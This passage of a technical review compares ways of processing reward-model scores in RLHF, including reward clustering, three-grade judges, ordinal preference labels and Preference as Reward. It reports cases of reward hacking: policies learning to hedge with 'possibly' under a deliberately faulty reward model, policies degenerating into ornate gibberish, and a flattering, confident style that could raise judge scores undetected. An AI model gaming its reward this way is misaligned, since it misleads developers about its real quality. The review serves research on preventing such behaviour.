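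| Hsieh joins Djokovic and Strýcová | 6.9 |
| The two clusters would merge | 20.6 (too wide) |

This puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one cluster and the remaining four answers in the second, the same split that the median threshold gives. Cabal and Farah, both correct, are still grouped with the two wrong answers. The result holds as long as the standard deviation of each answer's dropout readings is below about 2.6 points.

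Changing Δ would not help. Sock's score lies between Cabal's and Farah's, so when all the answers are equally uncertain, any cluster that contains both of them also contains Sock. A gap wide enough to tie Farah with Djokovic would tie Sock with Djokovic too. Like clipping and the median threshold, grouping can tie two answers but not reverse their order. (If one answer's readings vary much more than the others', the algorithm may leave it out of a cluster that spans its score, and this can flip an order by accident.)

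Clustering works better than a median threshold when the scores are close together. If all the answers to a prompt score within a few points of each other, they form one cluster and every advantage is zero, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't enlarge the small differences between them. A median threshold would still pass half of them. Clustering no longer prevents this when the scores spread wider than the gap used to separate clusters. Skywork's scores for the five correct Wimbledon answers span 18 points, so a group of only correct answers would be split in two.

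Clustering also limits the damage from an outlier. If Djokovic's score were wrongly +100, Djokovic would form a third cluster, and Strýcová's advantage would be 0.59, compared with −0.09 for normalised raw scores.

### Doubtful ties and arbitrary boundaries

Requiring all answers in a group to be within 10 points of each other can separate answers with close scores. Hsieh is 6.9 points from Djokovic and 7.2 from Cabal, but Djokovic and Cabal are 14.1 apart, so the algorithm can tie Hsieh with only one of them. It ties Hsieh with Djokovic. The difference between Hsieh's advantage and Cabal's then grows from 0.90 with raw scores to 2.02, although both answers are correct. A looser rule that compared only neighbouring scores would keep Hsieh and Cabal together, but it would also put all seven answers in one group.

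Two answers merge only if the estimated probability that their scores are close is high enough, so noisier readings lead to fewer ties. With any p* above one half, dropout noise can only prevent merges, not cause them. With p* at 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 points for each answer, scores must be within about 7.6 points to merge, compared with 10 when there is no noise. If the standard deviation is above 5.5 points, even two answers with the same average score stay separate. Statistical tests usually do the opposite and treat two values as equal until there is evidence that they differ.

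Four readings also give a poor estimate of the noise, typically wrong by about 40%. This may not matter much, because when Viswanathan and colleagues tried between 3 and 12 readings with Skywork V1, the average of discriminative ability and specificity stayed between 70.7% and 70.9%. But their main results show 74.9% for the same reward model with four readings, so the two experiments must differ in some other way. If the readings vary little compared with the gap, the method is close to sorting scores into bands at most 10 points wide, and most of the dropout procedure is unnecessary.

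### The price of choosing a gap

Clustering uses only differences between scores, so each prompt's arbitrary offset cancels. Reward models still score on different scales, so each needs its own gap. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the gaps using 13 handwritten prompts for which they had labelled the equally good answers. The gaps were 10 for the Skywork models, 5 for GRM (with p* at 0.6) and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

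These gaps are large. On the log-odds scale that comparison training is meant to produce, a gap of 10 predicts that 99.995% of judges would prefer the higher-scoring answer, yet the algorithm treats such a pair as a borderline tie. If that gap is right, Skywork's scores are very overconfident. ArmoRM's gap is wider than the whole spread of its Wimbledon scores, which is 0.053, so all the answers would form a single cluster and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Little would be lost here because ArmoRM ranks these answers so badly, but the same gap would erase correct distinctions on prompts where its scores are equally close.

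Thirteen prompts is also a small sample for choosing a setting that applies to all of training. Labelling which answers are equivalent is easy for factual questions but much harder for essays or advice, where reward models are most useful.

Using ranks as rewards discards the distance between clusters. Scores of 0, 11 and 100 get the same rewards as 0, 11 and 22. This limits the effect of the false +100, but it would also make a dangerous answer only one step worse than a mediocre one.

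The 15% slowdown mentioned earlier is a modest drop, from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts a minute. The estimate is rough because speeds varied by about 8 prompts a minute between runs. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach, but their own policies mostly did at least as well with clustered rewards as with raw ones.

### What a third grade reveals

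Some developers' scores have only a few levels from the start, because a language model judges whether each answer meets a list of criteria. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) argues that the judge should use at least three grades for each criterion. For example, it could mark a criterion as fully met, partially met or not met, for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

In this argument, each verdict comes from comparing an unreported score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and three answers score 8, 6 and 5. If training doubles every score's distance from the cutoff, the scores become 9, 5 and 3. The verdicts stay the same, even though the failing answers have become much worse. A second cutoff at 4, between "partially met" and "not met", would make the change visible because the last answer would drop a grade.

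Cole proves a more general version for normally distributed scores. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and cutoff τ, the share of answers that pass is Φ((μ − τ)/σ), so it depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the cutoff. At a cutoff of 7, for example, 16% of answers pass whether the scores have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 or mean 3 and standard deviation 4. At the extra cutoff of 4, however, the share graded "not met" is 31% in the first case and 60% in the second.

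With two known cutoffs, the frequencies of the three grades determine both the mean and the standard deviation of the scores, so any stretch of the scores changes at least one of those frequencies. Adding more pass/fail criteria does not have the same effect, because stretching each criterion's scores around its own cutoff changes no verdicts and so does not change how often the criteria agree.

Under the normality assumption, three grades are enough, and adding a fourth reveals no further stretches. More grades also make each one rarer. In Cole's data, the middle grade made up about 17% of ratings overall, but only 7% for one criterion. Without the normality assumption, any finite number of grades can hide some changes, because scores can move within a grade.

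Cole tested the idea on answers to MATH problems and to SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. A 27-billion-parameter judge graded the answers on seven criteria. Cole fitted normal distributions to the scores of 8,192 answers from each dataset, then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for 14 experiments in all. The stretching never changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts, but with three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

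The experiment confirms the algebra and shows that the effect is large enough to detect, but it does not show that training produces such stretches. The test used the exact form of both distributions, which a developer would have to estimate. The proof also assumes that the judge's cutoffs stay fixed, but in Cole's training runs, the largest unexplained shift in a cutoff was about eight times the typical sampling error on MATH and more than five times on SciBench.

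### Changes that look like improvement

Some changes stay hidden however many grades the judge uses. Cole models the score of answer i on criterion j as

Sᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where θᵢ is a factor shared by all the criteria, λⱼ is how strongly criterion j responds to it, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. When a policy improves, the average θ rises and each criterion's score rises in proportion to its λⱼ. A flattering, confident style could raise the scores in the same proportions. The two cases then produce identical scores, so even a judge that reported exact numbers could not tell them apart.

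To illustrate this, Cole constructed two hypothetical policies that matched in how often each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades occurred, but differed in predicted accuracy by 18.25 percentage points. Four searches through real answers found no natural example, so the danger is still theoretical. The shared-factor model fits MATH and SciBench only roughly. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, it predicted the changes in grades worse than assuming no change. Cole recommends checking apparent gains against outside evidence, such as correct answers withheld from training or an independent judge.

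### Keeping grades and cutting scores

A developer can reasonably follow both Cole's advice to keep grades and Viswanathan and colleagues' case for discarding detail, because they start from different scores. "Partially met" has a stated meaning, while the gap between −1.3 and −8.2 from Skywork may reflect only the fame of a tennis player. Cole's choice also concerns each criterion, not the final reward. The average of seven pass/fail verdicts already has eight possible values, and using three grades per criterion raises that to fifteen.

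They also have different aims. Cole studies which changes an observer could detect from the judge's output, and does not compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three. Extra grades that help an observer may not improve training. A pure stretch changes no pass/fail verdicts, so it doesn't affect the reward, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. The flattering style raises the reward, so training encourages it, and extra grades don't expose it.

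A developer can also train the policy on coarse rewards while recording the full scores and watching them for changes that the coarse rewards don't show.

### Reward models trained on ordered labels

Levels can also be introduced earlier, in the labels used to train the reward model. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for example, record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, using seven labels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for answers that are about equal. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2025) notes that training only on which answer people preferred discards ties and the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". The reward model is then never trained on pairs that people called equal, which may be one cause of oversensitivity.

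Developers have tried adjusting the usual loss to use these labels. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin of up to 3 points from the score gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences. Others gave strong preferences more weight or converted the labels to probabilities. In each case, the developers had to choose the margins, weights or probabilities by hand.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries from the data instead. Let s be the difference between two answers' scores. A series of thresholds divides the possible values of s into seven bands, one for each label, and the probability of a label is

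P(label) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s),

where σ is the sigmoid function again. If the band for "about equal" runs from −1 to 1, two answers with the same score get that label with probability 46%, and two answers 4 points apart get it with probability 4%. Training therefore penalises a reward model for scoring answers far apart when people considered them equal. The training also needs a penalty on large thresholds. Otherwise, once the model puts every pair in the right band, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the scores and thresholds together.

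The table compares the version with symmetric thresholds against the best of the three hand-tuned methods in each setting.

| Base model and labels | RewardBench, best hand-tuned (%) | RewardBench, learned thresholds (%) | RM-Bench, best hand-tuned (%) | RM-Bench, learned thresholds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
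| Zephyr-7B, HelpSteer2 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer3 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, HelpSteer3 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

Learned thresholds scored higher than the best of three hand-tuned methods in seven of the twelve comparisons, and about 0.2 points higher on average over all twelve. The gain is small, but comparing against the best of the three each time favours the hand-tuned methods. None of them was best throughout, so learning the thresholds at least saves a developer from having to choose one.

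Afsharrad and colleagues also compared learned thresholds with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, using Llama and HelpSteer2. Learned thresholds reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average score gap in the wrong direction from 3.83 to 0.50. The reduction in errors is meaningful, but the smaller gap is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also shrinks the scale of the scores.

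A test with corrupted labels suggests that the exact level matters little for ranking. Moving every label one step up or down at random gave a RewardBench average of 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference, so the reward model seems to learn mainly from the direction and rough strength of each choice.

Despite the seven bands, the reward model still gives each answer a continuous score, because the thresholds apply only to differences between answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds levels into the output. Its reward model assigns probabilities to ratings from 1 to 9 and uses the average rating as the score. Using the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by 8.7 to 17.5 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to ties.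 Such benchmarks mostly test whether a model scores the better answer higher, so they show the harm from these ties but little of the benefit. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on labels of good, normal and bad, tied to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. These labels are meant to give a rating the same meaning on every prompt, which comparisons alone cannot do.

Neither group trained policies, so it is unknown whether ordered labels reduce reward hacking. But these labels could supply the score gap that reward clustering needs. The width of the "about equal" band is how far apart two scores can be before people usually notice a difference, and it can be learned from HelpSteer2's 8,677 training pairs instead of 13 prompts. Adding the band to a finished reward model may work less well. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the three hand-tuned models after training, the best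 of them predicted the exact label for 16% of test pairs, barely above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven labels. The model that had learned its thresholds during training was right for 30%.

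## Which method does best in direct comparisons?

Two studies compare several score-processing methods on the same test, and in each the researchers' own method does best. Viswanathan and colleagues, who propose reward clustering, compare it with raw scores, clipping, dropout averaging and a median threshold, mostly on a benchmark and partly in GRPO training. Fu and colleagues, who propose Preference as Reward, compare nine ways of producing a reward for PPO.

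### Five methods on tied answers

The benchmark is the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, in which each prompt has one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treat all of a prompt's correct answers as equally good and all its wrong ones as equally bad. They set the tolerance at a tenth of each prompt's score range because this gave raw scores, the baseline, their best results in most settings, so the choice doesn't put the baseline at a disadvantage.

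The table gives the average of discriminative ability and specificity, in per cent. Clipping here means clipping the 20% of scores in the tails.

| Method | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 70.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 64.4 |
| Clipping | 71.6 | 70.7 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Dropout averaging | 70.7 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Median threshold | 64.0 | 63.7 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
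| Clustering | 74.9 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 70.7 |

Clustering comes first for all four reward models. Its lead over raw scores is clear for three of them, but for Skywork V2 it is only 1.5 points, and each of the two results has a standard deviation of 0.8 or 0.9. The median threshold comes last every time. It gets nearly the same result with every reward model, because it uses only the order of the scores and always splits the answers in half.

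Clipping raised the average for one reward model and lowered it for three. One reason may be that the measure counts two answers as tied when their scores differ by no more than a tenth of the score range. Clipping narrows that range, so some pairs of equally good answers no longer count as ties. For GRM, specificity fell from 41.4% to 33.9%.

Clustering raised GRM's specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does in training. A plain average of the two scores treats both kinds as equally harmful.

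### The benchmark's own measures favour other methods

RewardBench 2 normally scores the Ties subset differently, as 0.6 times accuracy plus 0.4 times margin. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Margin is the share of prompts on which the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

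| Method | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 80.2 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 49.4 |
| Clipping | 80.4 | 73.3 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Dropout averaging | 78.2 | 71.2 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Median threshold | 36.3 | 2.9 | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| Clustering | 69.8 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 43.7 |

By this measure, clustering does worse than raw scores for every reward model, and clipping does best for both Skywork models. Clustering does worse because it lowers accuracy, from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM and from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1. It creates ties, and a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer makes a prompt fail the accuracy test.

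Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the standard measures penalise oversensitivity too little, and that clustering improved the margin for three of the four reward models. But some of those margin figures are inconsistent with the definition of margin. A prompt that passes the margin test must also pass the accuracy test, because the spread in scores among correct answers can't be negative, so margin should never exceed accuracy. For Skywork V1 with a median threshold, margin is 86.3% and accuracy is 2.9%.

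This is probably because the scoring code lets a prompt pass the margin test when both gaps are zero, which happens when all the correct answers have the same reward as the best wrong one. For GRM after clustering, the margin score is 59.8% and accuracy is 35.3%, so at least 24.5% of prompts would have passed this way. Without them, the margin score would be at most 35.3%, below the 44.1% for raw scores. For ArmoRM it would be at most 36.3%, compared with 20.6% for raw scores, so that improvement may be partly real.

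Skywork V2 is the only reward model whose margin fell after clustering, and the only one for which the median threshold's margin and accuracy are equal, at 2.9%. Perhaps the researchers scored its ties under a stricter rule.

Clustering scores 74.9% for Skywork V1 in the main comparison but 70.9% in the test of dropout readings, and this unexplained gap matters more for the ranking. Specificity is also lower in the dropout test, at 43.6% against 52.5%, so the algorithm must have merged far fewer answers in that test. If 70.9% is the right figure, clustering beats raw scores on Skywork V1 by a tenth of a point and does worse than clipping.

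### A planted preference for hedging

Post-processing is meant to produce a better policy, but a benchmark shows only how a method changes the scores. Viswanathan and colleagues also ran two sets of training experiments, one comparing raw, clipped and clustered scores and the other comparing only raw and clustered scores. They report no training results for dropout averaging or the median threshold, so those methods' low rankings are based only on the benchmark.

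In the first experiment, they built two reward models with a known fault. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with precise instructions, and sorted the answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged, using words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the training pairs matched a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest matched a hedged answer with an equally correct confident one, and labelled the hedged answer as better. These mislabelled pairs made up 10% of the training data for one reward model and 20% for the other.

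Policies trained on raw scores followed instructions better at first, then got worse. Under the 20% reward model, they hedged more and more. At step 32, one policy answered a riddle with "casino" and added a "possibly". By step 112, it was using "possibly" throughout the answer. With clustered scores, the policy settled on a stable answer by step 64. It still hedged a little but kept its ability to follow instructions.

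Clipping did well with the 10% reward model but very badly with the 20% one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the faulty preference carries more weight, clipping removes the reward for the main task instead of the reward for the fault. To see how this could happen, suppose correctness and hedging each add a fixed amount to the score, and clipping keeps scores between 2 and 4.

| Answer | Correctness worth 4, hedging 2 | After clipping | Correctness worth 2, hedging 4 | After clipping |
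|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct, confident | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, hedged | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Clipping removes whichever reward is smaller, so it leaves a perfect signal when correctness is worth more than hedging, but teaches the policy only to hedge when hedging is worth more. The limits in this example are tighter than a 20% cut would usually give, so in practice clipping would remove the smaller reward less completely. The explanation also requires that hedging outweighed correctness in at least some groups under the 20% reward model. That is plausible even with a minority of hedging pairs, because a network can detect a word like "possibly" more easily than it can check whether an answer follows instructions.

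If this account is right, clipping strengthens whichever feature already dominates the scores, so a developer who doesn't know which feature that is can't predict whether clipping will help. Clustering has a similar risk because it removes differences smaller than its gap. If correctness had the smaller effect on the scores, clustering would remove the reward for it too.

The result comes from three runs per method, with a fault that the researchers designed. That fault, a bonus for a few words, is close to the kind of small, steady error that clustering should remove. Faults in ordinary reward models may be larger or harder to distinguish from real differences in quality.

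### Clustered scores with ordinary reward models

The second experiment used the four reward models from the benchmark. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half came from sets of mathematics problems and precise instructions, and half from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The policy received only the reward model's scores, even on problems with known answers. They trained with two KL coefficients and three random seeds, sampled eight answers per prompt, and tested the policies on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and instruction following (IFEval).

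The table shows the percentage of MATH problems solved, with the standard deviation over three runs. The model solved 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Raw, KL 0.01 | Clustered, KL 0.01 | Raw, KL 0.05 | Clustered, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
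| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

By the paper's count, clustering improved results in ten of 24 comparisons across the three tests, with fourteen draws and no losses. A comparison counts as a draw when the ranges within one standard deviation of the two averages overlap. If the methods were equally good and the results normally distributed, two sets of three runs would fail to overlap about 8% of the time, which would give about two wins or losses in 24 comparisons. Clustering did much better than that, although the 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of settings, each tested three times.

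However, this rule can count a comparison as a draw even when a run has failed. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, clustering lowered the average on MATH by 18 points, which counts as a draw because the spread is so wide. One of the three runs had failed, and the figures are consistent with two runs near 50% and one near zero. In the failed run, the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question that followed them. The same fault appeared with ArmoRM scores at the weaker penalty, where policies trained on clustered scores ended nine points below the untrained model. Raw scores also caused it, probably more often, judging by ArmoRM's averages of about 20%.

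Viswanathan and colleagues say that clustering maintained or improved training with every reward model they tried. That is true under their rule, but the MATH average with Skywork V2 fell at both penalties. Skywork V2 also gained least from clustering on the benchmark, which is some evidence for their measures. The benchmark's standard score predicted that clustering would make all four reward models worse for training, but MATH results improved with three of them.

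Much of the benefit of clustering comes from avoiding harm. The clearest example is GRM at the weaker KL penalty, where training on raw scores lowered the policy's MATH score by 7.7 points and training on clustered scores lowered it by 1.3. Keeping the raw scores and raising the KL coefficient to 0.05 worked better still, bringing the policy to 48.5%. At that setting, clustering added only half a point for GRM and 0.7 for Skywork V1. ArmoRM is the only reward model for which clustering fixed the problem with raw scores and the stronger penalty didn't.

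All three tests have answers or instructions that a program can check. Developers need reward models mainly for tasks where a program can't check the response, such as the WildChat half of the training prompts. The experiment doesn't measure whether clustering improved the policy's answers on such tasks.

### Nine rewards for PPO

Fu and colleagues tested their methods on open-ended requests. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the UltraFeedback prompts from their ceiling experiment, then compared the final policies with the starting model on two benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage that longer answers tend to have. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

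Three of the rows describe changes to the reward model instead of to the scores: averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM), giving one reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and adding a penalty on large values during its training. Running standardisation subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range.

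| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average answer length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping at running limits | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Running standardisation | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Penalised reward model | 0.0 | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Separate length output | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
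| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Five of the nine policies in the table lost almost every comparison, while the other four did about as well as the starting model or better. A policy with a win rate of 0.1% had stopped giving usable answers. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on raw scores produced a string of ornate phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens, with a few technical words mixed in.

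The order among the surviving methods is less certain. Preference as Reward leads on both benchmarks, but the table gives only one figure per method and doesn't show how much scores vary over repeated runs. The log-sigmoid scores slightly below the starting model on the length-controlled win rate but above it on the uncontrolled one, at 53.8%. It beats the weight-averaged reward models on MT-Bench but scores 13 points lower than them on AlpacaEval.

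The comparison also uses the last checkpoint of each run. The policy trained on raw scores was much better before it began to hack the reward, so the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% mostly measures how long each run avoids reward hacking. A developer who tests checkpoints regularly would lose much less by using raw scores than the table suggests.

Fu and colleagues continued training with the three best methods for a second pass through the data. The win rates for min–max scaling and the weight-averaged reward models fell, while the win rate for Preference as Reward stayed high. This is better evidence for the sigmoid than its narrow lead after one pass.

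### Shape or scale?

Surprisingly, min–max scaling worked. At any moment in training it only shifts and rescales the scores, so it preserves the relative gaps between answers, without capping high scores or flattening out as they rise. Running standardisation also shifts and rescales the scores, but it failed completely. Both functions are straight lines, so their shape cannot explain the difference in results.

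Min–max scaling and standardising shrink the scores by different amounts, which changes how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy. All nine runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005. Dividing the scores by a number has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying the coefficient by that number. If the running range is 20 points, min–max scaling is equivalent to using raw scores with a coefficient of 0.1. If the standard deviation is 3 points, standardising is equivalent to using a coefficient of 0.015. Both figures are assumptions, but the range of a large set of scores is usually several times its standard deviation.

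Fu and colleagues had already found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with unshaped scores, so min–max scaling may have worked mainly by strengthening the KL penalty. The same applies in part to Preference as Reward. Its slope is 0.25 when an answer scores the same as its reference, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.02, and 0.01 when the answer scores 4.6 points higher, which corresponds to 0.5. Unlike with a fixed coefficient, the penalty therefore gets stronger as the policy's scores rise, which could be why the sigmoid held up in the second pass.

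Shrinking the rewards also makes the value model's task easier, and Fu and colleagues prefer this explanation. Their PPO code normalises the advantages in each batch, so smaller rewards don't simply mean smaller updates. Separating the two explanations would require tuning the KL coefficient for each method and comparing the best results, or comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did for the log-sigmoid.

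### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared Preference as Reward with raw scores on four base models and three algorithms, using about 43,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO and A2C (advantage actor–critic), an older method that, like PPO, has a value model but doesn't clip the probability ratios. They left out the other shaping methods to save computation. The table gives win rates against the starting model where the paper reports them.

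| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | raw declines, sigmoid keeps improving | raw falls to 0.40, sigmoid ends near 0.74 | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw falls to 0, sigmoid stable | raw falls from about 0.5 to 0, sigmoid improves modestly | both decline slightly at the end |
| Llama-3.1-8B | raw collapses, sigmoid stays above 0.6 | both stable | raw ends at 0.52, sigmoid near 0.62 |
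| Qwen3-4B | both improve | both stable, little improvement | raw ends at 0.84, sigmoid at 0.81 |

The sigmoid has a clear advantage in three of the four PPO comparisons, two of the four with A2C and one of the four with GRPO. In several of the runs where raw scores did worst, the reward model's score eventually collapsed along with the win rate. With Gemma2-2B under A2C, for example, the score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the answers got worse, and then dropped to about 1.7. The rise is reward hacking. A policy that hacks a reward keeps the score high, so the drop must have another cause. It looks like a breakdown of the training process, and these collapses all happened with algorithms that use a value model.

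The PPO and GRPO results are not fully comparable, because Fu and colleagues chose the learning rate and length of training separately for each combination. With Gemma2-2B, PPO trained on half of the prompts, about 21,500, and reward hacking with raw scores began after roughly 10,000. GRPO trained on a fifth, about 8,600, so it stopped before that point. GRPO's learning rate was more than three times as high, so it may have changed the policy just as much, but the run is too short to show that GRPO would have stayed stable.

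Fu and colleagues also trained each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs without a reward model. PPO with the sigmoid beat DPO on Gemma2-2B. DPO reached 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B, well above either version of GRPO, and had a higher final win rate than A2C and GRPO on Gemma2-9B. For a developer who already has a good set of preference pairs, DPO may work better than any method of processing reward scores.

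To check the GPT-5-nano judge, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers by hand. They preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the judge, and each researcher's choices matched the judge's on about three quarters of the pairs. All 200 pairs came from one setting, Gemma2-2B trained by PPO with the sigmoid, so the ratings support the judge's estimate of how good those policies were but can't confirm its ranking of one method above another.

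### Why the two rankings do not combine

Clustering and Preference as Reward are hard to rank against each other because raw scores are the only method that both studies tested in the same form. Both studies include clipping, but Viswanathan and colleagues clip the tails of the scores, while Fu and colleagues clip at one standard deviation from a running mean. Both also include averaging, but one study averages dropout readings from a single reward model and the other averages the weights of five reward models.

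Raw scores are a poor reference point too, because algorithms process them differently. GRPO's normalisation cancels shifts and rescaling, so min–max scaling and running standardisation would give practically the same advantages as raw scores. The method that came second under PPO, 67 points ahead of raw scores, would therefore be practically equivalent to them in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments. Clustering and the median threshold can't be used as is in Fu and colleagues' PPO code, because they need a group of answers to each prompt and the code samples only one.

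Neither study varies per-prompt normalisation on its own. Viswanathan and colleagues use GRPO's full normalisation throughout. Clustering might look better or worse beside mean-only normalisation, which already keeps advantages small when scores are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues switch between algorithms that do and don't divide by the group's standard deviation, but they change the value model at the same time.

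The studies also differ in their starting conditions, which could change how the methods rank. One study used strong public reward models and an instruction-tuned policy with 8 billion parameters. The other used a 2-billion-parameter policy, a reward model with about 70% accuracy, and a KL coefficient between a tenth and a half as large. Under conditions like the second study's, a method is useful if it prevents collapse. With a good reward model and a stronger KL penalty, there is little collapse to prevent and the methods differ less, as the results for Skywork V1 show.

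The sigmoid's weak results under GRPO probably matter more for current practice than its large lead under PPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes algorithms without a value model, particularly GRPO, as the mainstream choice.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated either comparison independently. The closest thing to an outside test is *GEOALIGN*, in which Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used Preference as Reward as one of several baselines. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Anthropic's preference data, using rewards from ArmoRM, and report that their own method did better.

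Zhou and colleagues object to score processing in general because capping, reweighting and filtering change how much an answer counts, but two answers with the same high score can push the policy in different directions. For each pair of answers to a prompt, their method takes the policy's internal representation of both and computes the direction from the lower-scoring answer to the higher-scoring one. A small network, retrained at every step, projects these directions into a space where most of them roughly agree. The method then replaces each answer whose directions depart sharply from the consensus with another from the same group. Half of the time, the replacement is the highest-scoring answer remaining. An answer that earns its score through a trick may stand out even if its score looks ordinary, but a trick that most of the answers share would become part of the consensus.

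This experiment may be a weak test of the sigmoid because of ArmoRM's scale. Its scores for the Wimbledon answers all lie within 0.053 of each other. When an answer scores 0.05 above the reference, the sigmoid differs from a straight line by less than 0.03%, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of a linear rescaling. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled ArmoRM's scores before applying the sigmoid, their baseline was close to training on raw scores. The sigmoid only has an effect when scores are in something like log-odds units, so a fair replication would have to use a reward model that produces such scores or fit the scale first.
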